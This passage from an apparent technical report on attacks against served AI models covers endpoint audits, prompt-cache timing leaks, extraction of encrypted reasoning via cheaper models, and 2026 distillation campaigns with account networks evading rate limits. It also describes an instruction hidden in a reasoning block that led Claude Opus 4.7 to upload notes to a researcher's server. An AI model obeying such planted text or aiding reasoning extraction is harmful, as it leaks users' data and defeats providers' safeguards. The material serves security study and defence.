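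Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

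In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's model. Eleven failed:

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
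| Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because tests of 31 endpoints at a 1% error level would produce at most about 0.3 false alarms on average. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, even though that is a different company's model. The Perplexity version's replies also varied less. In three attempts to continue a passage about a book, it gave the same publisher and the year 1988 every time, while the original model's attempts disagreed.

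A failed test does not show what the provider changed or whether the change made the model worse. On programming problems, the size of the discrepancy accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Passing also does not prove that the models are identical, since all of Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

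A security tester who developed an attack on Meta's file may therefore have run it against a different model at about a third of these endpoints. A customer could have checked beforehand, since each audit cost less than a dollar.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The customer generates about 100 replies on a local reference model and ranks the endpoint's reply among them by the probability that model assigns to each. If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank should be about equally common. An endpoint that favours safer wording would produce too many high ranks. The test requires the reference model's probabilities, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

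A provider could in principle attach to each reply a cryptographic proof that it came from the promised model. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image network, so the method is too slow for large language models for now.

### Silent updates and varying replies

Customers of a closed model have no reference file, so Gao and colleagues suggest saving an endpoint's replies to a fixed set of prompts and later using the same test to compare them with new replies. A failed test shows that the provider has changed something but doesn't identify the change.

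If an attack succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts in March and in 45 of 100 in June, the fall of 15 percentage points suggests a real change but does not prove one, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between two such runs. Even a clear fall would not reveal its cause, but a tester who saved replies to harmless prompts on both dates can check whether the service's general behaviour changed too.

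Replies can also vary when nobody has updated anything. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, repeatedly sent identical text to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers differed between replies by 0.00001 to 0.0001, even though such a model picks no words at random. Most of the unusually fast replies contained slightly different numbers from those that arrived at normal speed. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stored some intermediate results at lower precision and ran different requests on different models of graphics processor.

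Variations this small make no difference to a customer searching documents, but in an image service's scores they would hinder an attacker who estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, much as rounding does.

### What response times reveal

The unusually fast replies came from a prompt cache. A language model has to process the whole prompt before writing the first word of its reply, and many services keep the intermediate results for a while. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and starts replying sooner. The rest of the prompt can differ, because chat models process each token using only the tokens before it.

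A shared cache can leak information between customers. If a long prompt gets a fast reply the first time a customer sends it, someone else has probably sent the same opening recently. A copy of the model on a laptop has only one user, so its cache can't reveal another customer's prompts.

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024. From one account, acting as the victim, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. From another, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a new ending, and measured the time until the first token arrived. For comparison, they timed new random prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and looked for the time cutoff at which the two sets differed most. For example, if 80% of the prompts with the repeated opening but only 10% of the new ones got a first token within 0.2 seconds, the gap at that cutoff would be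 70 percentage points.

They reported caching only if chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100 million audits. They tested first with a single user, then with two users in one organisation, and then with two unrelated customers.

The audit found caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model, which at OpenAI was the embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies documented. The audit's timing tests did not detect DeepSeek's documented cache, so a negative result does not show that a provider has no cache.

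An attacker can exploit the leak only by exactly guessing a long opening of someone else's prompt. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance as they became very short. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct other people's prompts token by token because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Checking a guess also caches it, so the attacker's second measurement may be fast even if nobody else sent the text. Gu and colleagues consider fixed templates with blanks for private details a more plausible target, since the attacker already knows most of the text.

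The timings also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model must be decoder-only if it is a transformer, a detail the company had not published. Only a decoder-only transformer, which reads text strictly from left to right, can reuse the start of a prompt with a different ending.

The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. A separate cache for each user stops the leak between customers and should keep most of the speed, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. It does not hide the model's architecture, which would require turning the cache off or delaying the replies it speeds up.

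### Reasoning blocks that worked anywhere

A more serious leak in 2026 came from the way providers carried a model's reasoning from one request to the next. Providers hide this reasoning partly because it is valuable for training a copy of the model, but the model may need it later in the conversation. To avoid storing it for every customer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypted it and returned it to the customer's program, which sent it back with the next request. The provider then decrypted it and gave it to the model.

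The blocks used authenticated encryption, which protects against tampering as well as reading. The provider uses a secret key to compute a short code from a block's contents, and rejects any block whose code does not match the contents. The code can also cover context, called associated data, such as the customer's account number. The providers' codes proved that a block was genuine and unaltered, but did not tie it to the customer, the conversation or, in most cases, the model it came from.

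The cryptographer Matthew Green described the problem in May 2026 in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Encrypted reasoning blocks from one session worked in another, even under a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked with different models, while Anthropic's models were more restrictive. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers. According to a later paper, the providers acknowledged no security implications when he reported the issue.

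*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's hidden reasoning could be extracted through a cheaper model from the same provider. Encryption protects a reasoning block in transit, but the model that receives it reads plain text. The strongest models had extensive training against revealing their reasoning. The cheaper models had less, and they could read the stronger models' blocks. In July 2026 the attack worked at all three providers. Among the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced blocks that the others could not read.

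The researchers had no original text to check the results against, so they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported billing for on 120 programming problems. The lengths were usually about the same. This makes it unlikely that the cheaper models were merely summarising, but does not prove that every word was right.

Someone copying a model could have decoded 10,000 long traces for about $720. Decoding also posed a less obvious risk to other customers, because developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and these logs contain the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords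 and the keys that programs use to log in to a service.

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but because each session has many blocks, 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one item. These totals include benchmark runs, where the personal data may be invented. Sessions from real users leaked 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. A language model labelled the data, and outsiders cannot recheck individual items because the researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

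Editing the visible log would not have protected careful users. In the real sessions, 64 of 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The model may have drawn them from its memory of earlier conversations, or the user may have removed them before publishing the text. Requests to clean up a log were a common cause of leaks, because the model's hidden reasoning listed the values it was supposed to remove.

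Because the blocks were portable, Panfilov and colleagues could also hide an instruction inside one and place it in the log of a long research task. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the task, it treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and uploaded its notes to the researchers' server after every change. Inspecting the readable log would have revealed nothing suspicious.

The researchers reported the flaw to the model providers, Microsoft, and Hugging Face before publishing in August. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. In September, Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had confirmed the researchers' attack paths and closed a route that let someone holding another user's block recover its contents. OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken the encryption or reached its stored conversations. That is consistent with a design error, since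 the system was decrypting genuine blocks for the wrong people.

### Tying a block to its conversation

Each missing tie has its own repair:

| What the block was not tied to | What this made possible | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| User | Recovering secrets from other people's published logs | Include the account in the associated data and reject anyone else's request |
| Conversation | Moving a block into a different or invented conversation | Include the session and a fingerprint of the preceding block |
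| Model | Having a weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning | Reject blocks from models that the current one should not read |

For the conversation, Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain. Each new block's associated data would contain

link = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(previous block ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

where ‖ joins pieces of data, the salts are extra values mixed in, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes. Suppose Alice's program holds the third block of her session 7. If Bob sends it, the user does not match. If Alice sends it in session 8, the session does not match, and if she replaces the second block, the fingerprint does not match. In all three cases the server recomputes the link, gets a different value and rejects the block.

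The chain makes replay attacks harder because a single block from a published log is no longer enough, but an attacker can still replay an entire conversation in order.

Tying reasoning blocks too strictly to the conversation history would break ordinary uses, such as branching a conversation to try two approaches, deleting old messages to save space, or continuing with a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues suggest checking that the remaining blocks are in the right order instead of requiring the complete history. A provider could avoid the problem by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer only a random reference number, but it would then have to store far more data.

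None of this protects blocks that are already published. For those, the provider has to retire the old key and refuse every block made with it, which prevents honest customers from resuming old sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a limited period in which verified owners can have their blocks reissued. They also point out that the model must still read whatever it receives, so encrypted reasoning stays secret only if the model resists requests to reveal it.

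OpenAI adopted a similar tie in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the service now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning blocks.

OpenAI measured the overall effect with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports. The attacks came from six models, according to OKDIARIO.

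These are OpenAI's internal figures for its own product, and the two models differ in more than the tie. OpenAI also trained the newer model to refuse extraction attempts and added filters for requests and replies. The second pair of figures suggests that these other measures mattered a great deal, because an attack on the current request does not need to move a block. Even the lowest rate leaves some risk from attackers who can try many times. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, 10,000 attempts would produce about 20 successes.

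### Unsafe files, server bugs and exhausted capacity

A served model also has the weaknesses of ordinary software, including in how the server loads it. Developers long saved PyTorch models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Accuracy tests alone would not reveal the attack, because the model itself may work perfectly. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout.

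Serving software can make the same mistake with data from the network. In 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, fixed an optional component that unpacked pickled data from any machine able to reach it. That year Nvidia also patched a chain of flaws in its Triton server that let remote attackers without an account run code on it. An attacker who takes over a server can usually copy the model file, moving from black-box to white-box access without extracting anything through the model's replies.

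Attackers can also make a service unavailable without finding a bug. A language model runs another pass through its network for each token of a reply, so a short request that triggers a very long reply uses far more computing than an ordinary one. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for such requests that needs only access to the endpoint. The attacker repeatedly adjusts a prompt to make the reply longer, checking the reply's length each time. A prompt of 100 tokens can correspond to more than 400,000 adjustable numbers inside a model, so the method searches a much smaller set of combinations.

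The search found prompts that produced excessively long replies from commercial services based on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. To measure the damage, Li and colleagues attacked their own 16-processor server. Five requests a minute made replies up to 100 times slower and cut the server's output to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the server failed completely.

Limiting the number of requests gives little protection here. If an ordinary reply has 500 tokens and a malicious request produces 30,000, five malicious requests a minute produce as much output as 300 ordinary ones. A provider can cap the length of replies or limit tokens instead of requests. With a cap of 4,000 tokens per reply, the five requests would produce only as much output as 40 ordinary ones. A large commercial service has far more than 16 processors, and its customers usually pay for every token they receive,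 so the same attack would need many more requests and cost the attacker more.

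## Attacks on record and what practitioners report

In most laboratory tests, the attacker has access to either the model file or the endpoint. In the recorded cases, attackers used whatever they could reach, and several used both. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes two such attacks step by step. In one, testers at Microsoft stole a model file and used it to prepare an attack on the endpoint. In the other, researchers who could see only an email filter's scores used them to build their own model.

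### A stolen file and a leaked score

Microsoft's red team attacked an internal Azure service in order to disrupt it, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. MITRE records these steps:

1. The team gathered information about the target model.
2. It entered the company's network with a valid account.
3. It found the model file and the training data, and copied both out by ordinary hacking.
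4. Working offline, it used the file and the data to craft adversarial examples.
5. It sent these to the model's endpoint to check that they worked on the production system.
6. It replayed them and achieved its goal.

The team did all its searching offline, in step 4, so Microsoft had a better chance of stopping the attack earlier, when the team logged in and copied the model.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* probably describes the same exercise. People requested computing resources through a web portal, and a model chose the physical machine for each request. The team started with working credentials because it assumed a real attacker could get some by phishing or from an employee who reused a password.

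In the 2019 email case, the attackers were researchers at the company Silent Break Security, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a page based on MITRE's data. They noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its model's scores into the header of each message, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a small neural network to predict them from the words in an email. The score they chose ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers meaning safer messages.

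They then searched the copy for influential words and found, for example, that "software" and "unsub" were associated with bad scores. They used these findings to write malicious emails that the real filter scored as safe. AVID notes that the flaw is listed in the US National Vulnerability Database as CVE-2019-20634.

Proofpoint did not intend to offer a prediction endpoint. A sender was supposed to learn at most whether an email had arrived, which is one bit of information. But the email header included scores between 1 and 999, each of which can carry almost ten bits, so senders had score-based access instead of label-only access. Removing the scores from the header would close this route without changing the model.

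MITRE's catalogue includes other attacks that combined offline preparation with a live target:

| Target | What the team worked on offline | What it took from the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Azure service | Stolen model file and training data | Confirmation that the finished inputs worked |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Copy trained on leaked scores | Scores for many emails |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | Substitute trained on the detector's verdicts | Verdicts on a collection of files |
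| Commercial face-identification service | Substitute trained on public data | The list of people the service could name |

The Kaspersky product ran partly on the customer's computer, where it extracted features from each file and sent them to a classifier in the cloud. The researchers could only query the classifier, but they learned which features it used by reverse-engineering the local program. Most of the malware they altered using the substitute model evaded the real detector. The team that attacked the face-identification service printed its optimised pattern and placed it in front of a camera.

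Some developers unintentionally give attackers the model file by shipping it inside an app. Another team in the catalogue downloaded apps from Google's Play store and extracted their models with an ordinary unpacking tool. The team could then insert a backdoor, a hidden rule that overrides the model when a chosen object comes into view. To harm anyone, an attacker would still have to get the altered app onto a victim's phone.

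### The campaigns that companies have reported

All of these teams were testing defences. The largest attacks that companies attribute to real adversaries are distillation campaigns by competitors. In an early case, Google reported that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

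In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying abilities from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax concentrated on programming and using software tools, while Moonshot also collected material on computer vision and data analysis. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which makes Claude's grades the reward signal for another model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship.

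Anthropic's second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed on 10 September. It named seven developers, and the numbers had grown. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
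| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning before answering, then used the results to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Moonshot's method was harder to recognise. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own chatbot Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some requests that reached its models through other companies' tools. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that some of the forwarded conversations contained sensitive information. Because the forwarded requests came from real people with ordinary problems, a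 detector that compares the content of new queries with normal traffic would find little difference.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller campaign. The operators tried to get the models' hidden reasoning, partly by moving encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another. Low-level activity began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had stopped them by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

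OpenAI reported the number of attempts but not how many succeeded. Even if all 16,000 had succeeded, they would have produced far less material than the campaigns against Claude. Griot and colleagues trained their student models on about 283,000 reasoning traces from each teacher. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account are about half that number, but Anthropic did not say how many contained reasoning.

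The US government made broader accusations. An April White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development work.

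### How account networks get round limits

Providers usually set their limits per account. If each account may send 1,000 requests a day, someone who wants a million a day needs 1,000 accounts that all run at the limit. With 20,000 accounts, each has to send only 50, which looks like ordinary use. The reported figures imply very different loads:

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each, per day |
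|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on OpenAI's models, 24–25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 |
| Questions that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu's collection of Claude's reasoning, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba's busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |

No reasonable limit would stop a user who sends two or six requests a day. Even 280 would not be unusual for a programmer, because a coding agent may call the model at every step of a task. A limit low enough to block Zhipu's accounts would therefore also block many honest customers.

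Developers in China also use intermediaries because Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Resellers buy access elsewhere and pass it on. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and several cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The US agencies call such resellers "transfer stations" and say that some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

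A reseller hides its customers from the provider, which can see that 500 accounts share a payment card but not which customer sent a particular request. A campaign can also use several routes at once. If it divides a million requests a day equally among the provider's own API, two cloud platforms and an aggregator (a company that offers many models through one interface), each receives only a quarter of them. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies' software automatically switches to another route when one closes.

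Closing accounts makes copying more expensive but does not end it. Suppose a new account costs $1 to set up and sends 40 requests an hour. If the provider closes it after a week, it has made 6,720 requests at a setup cost of about 0.015 cents each. If the provider closes it after two hours, it has made 80 requests at 1.25 cents each. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned within hours.

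Providers therefore look for links between accounts. Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked DeepSeek's accounts, according to Anthropic. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are not normal. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. They also want model companies, cloud platforms and aggregators to pool their data, because each sees only part of a campaign.

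### How far the accusations are proven

The accusations come from companies that compete with the accused and from those companies' government. Nobody has published the server logs. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. However, a provider has some reason to stay silent, since publishing a report shows customers and investors that its defences failed.

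To prove its case, a provider would have to show who controlled the accounts and that the replies were used to train another model. Anthropic bases its February attributions on IP addresses, infrastructure, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it.

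The timing evidence is weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company collecting training data would probably do this, but so would ordinary customers who want the latest model. Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released its own model.

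Anthropic's figures for Alibaba changed between June and September. In June it told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). The September report gives 151 million exchanges from May to July and mentions only 3,500 accounts. The exchange counts are compatible, since they imply at least 122 million exchanges in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is below the reported peak of nearly 3 million. The account numbers are compatible only if the 3,500 were those active at the peak, or if Anthropic changed how it counts accounts.

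The advisory contains errors that anyone can check. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March |
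| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May |
| Grok 4 | July |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August |
| GPT-5 | August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September |

DeepSeek cannot have trained the original V3 or R1 on any of these. It released updated versions of V3 throughout 2025, so the agencies may have meant the whole family. Even then, the list would be partly wrong, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May, before the last four models existed. The agencies also say that this copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, which rules out the three models from August and September.

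Another oddity is that the list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to learn from that model. These mistakes do not disprove the general accusation, but they make the advisory poor evidence about which model was used to train which. The advisory also adds less independent support than it seems to, because Anthropic shares its indicators with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them.

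OpenAI was more cautious in its attribution. It said it did not know whether all the operators were part of one group, and it tied only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link. Individuals associated with a company may also act without its instructions.

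Tom's Hardware reports that in July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models in this way. Moonshot's denial concerns only the origin of that model, so it could be true even if Moonshot's staff had collected Claude's replies for some other purpose, such as testing. On 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American advisory. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

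Someone probably ran large, coordinated campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar methods, and Panfilov and colleagues had shown independently in July that hidden reasoning was easy to extract. Only the accusers have seen the evidence of who organised the campaigns. It is even less certain how much the copied replies improved any Chinese model, because the number of exchanges does not measure what a student model learned.

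### What countermeasures have achieved

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that new classifiers cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

Anthropic can measure only the distillation that it recognises. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 million tokens a week, all through accounts that Anthropic had identified, and now collect 5 million through such accounts and 30 million through accounts that Anthropic takes for ordinary customers. Anthropic would report a 95% reduction, but the true figure would be 65%. This is a reason to treat the claimed reduction as an upper estimate, although the gap between the claimed and true figures may be small.

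Some distillers may have moved to easier targets. Infobae reported that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its sources said Anthropic's stricter protection had pushed the companies towards OpenAI.

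These October claims come from anonymous sources and remain unverified. IBTimes UK found no published logs, account records or training data to support them, and none of the companies had confirmed them. Similar answers from two models would not prove the claims, because both models may have learned from the same public text.

In November OpenAI said that it acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in attempts to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO. OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. The number reflects OpenAI's effort, but it could be high either because OpenAI catches most campaigns or because the operators easily replace their accounts.

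The US agencies also recommend a less visible defence, in which providers slightly alter their replies, much as in antidistillation sampling, but only when they suspect distillation. They warn in the same advisory that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to spot such changes. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without being told why.

### What attackers do and what practitioners see

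Most attackers outside these campaigns seem to use much simpler methods than those in research papers. In the 2022 position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, which helps explain why companies have given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They drew on three case studies and a review of papers from leading security conferences, not on a survey of practitioners.

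A fraud case in MITRE's catalogue fits this description. A man used stolen identities and fake driving licences, which showed his own face under various wigs, to apply for unemployment benefits in California. The model used by the identity service ID.me correctly matched his selfies to the photographs on the licences, so he got some claims through by deceiving only the process around it.

In another example, recorded in PromptRiskDB, attackers used tricks such as masking to get phishing pages past a model that looks for visual imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detection system still caught the pages. In a test of that model alone, every such page would have counted as a success for the attacker.

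Such cases cannot show how often attackers use more elaborate methods, since offline work on a stolen file leaves few traces. Surveys of practitioners can partly fill this gap because they cover systems with no recorded incident.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, interviewed people from 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. This is probably the source of the "almost 90%" that Dark Reading attributes to a Microsoft survey. The figure describes how prepared the organisations were, not whether they had been attacked, and a sample of 28 is too small to represent industry as a whole.

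*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners about incidents and concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. It also cites an earlier interview study of 15 practitioners, which found evidence of rudimentary attacks, and an earlier study of 83 practitioners, which found little awareness of security. Low awareness complicates the comparison, because people who do not look for attacks on models will rarely report them.

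Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), presented at a security conference in 2024. Their survey relates more closely to the difference between a file and an endpoint, because it asked whether participants' systems gave access to the training data, queries, the model's parameters and its outputs. The counts and the last column in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

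| Access in practice | Participants | Share of all 271 | Share of the 203 complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 89 | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| None | 68 | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Queries only | 20 | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Everything except the model | 7 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Everything except the training data | 5 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Everything | 5 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Other combinations | 9 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
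| Incomplete answers | 68 | 25.1% | – |

The 32.8% in the first row understates how many systems allow black-box attacks. It leaves out participants who gave access to more than queries and outputs, and it counts incomplete answers as refusals. Among the 203 complete answers, at least 106 (52%) allowed access to both queries and outputs. Only 5% to 8% gave access to the parameters. White-box access was therefore rare in this sample, but many systems gave the customer-level access that most black-box tests assume.

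In a third of the complete answers, respondents reported no access at all. To attack such a system, someone would have to break in first, as Microsoft's team did, or prepare inputs elsewhere and get them to the model indirectly. An attacker can use only transfer attacks against the 20 systems that accept queries but return nothing.

The answers describe what practitioners believe about their own systems, and those beliefs can be wrong. Someone at Proofpoint surveyed before 2019 might well have answered that outsiders could not see the model's outputs. Grosse and colleagues counted systems without counting attackers or considering the value of what each system protects, so a widely used language-model service has the same weight as a small internal tool. These surveys all predate the distillation campaigns of 2026.
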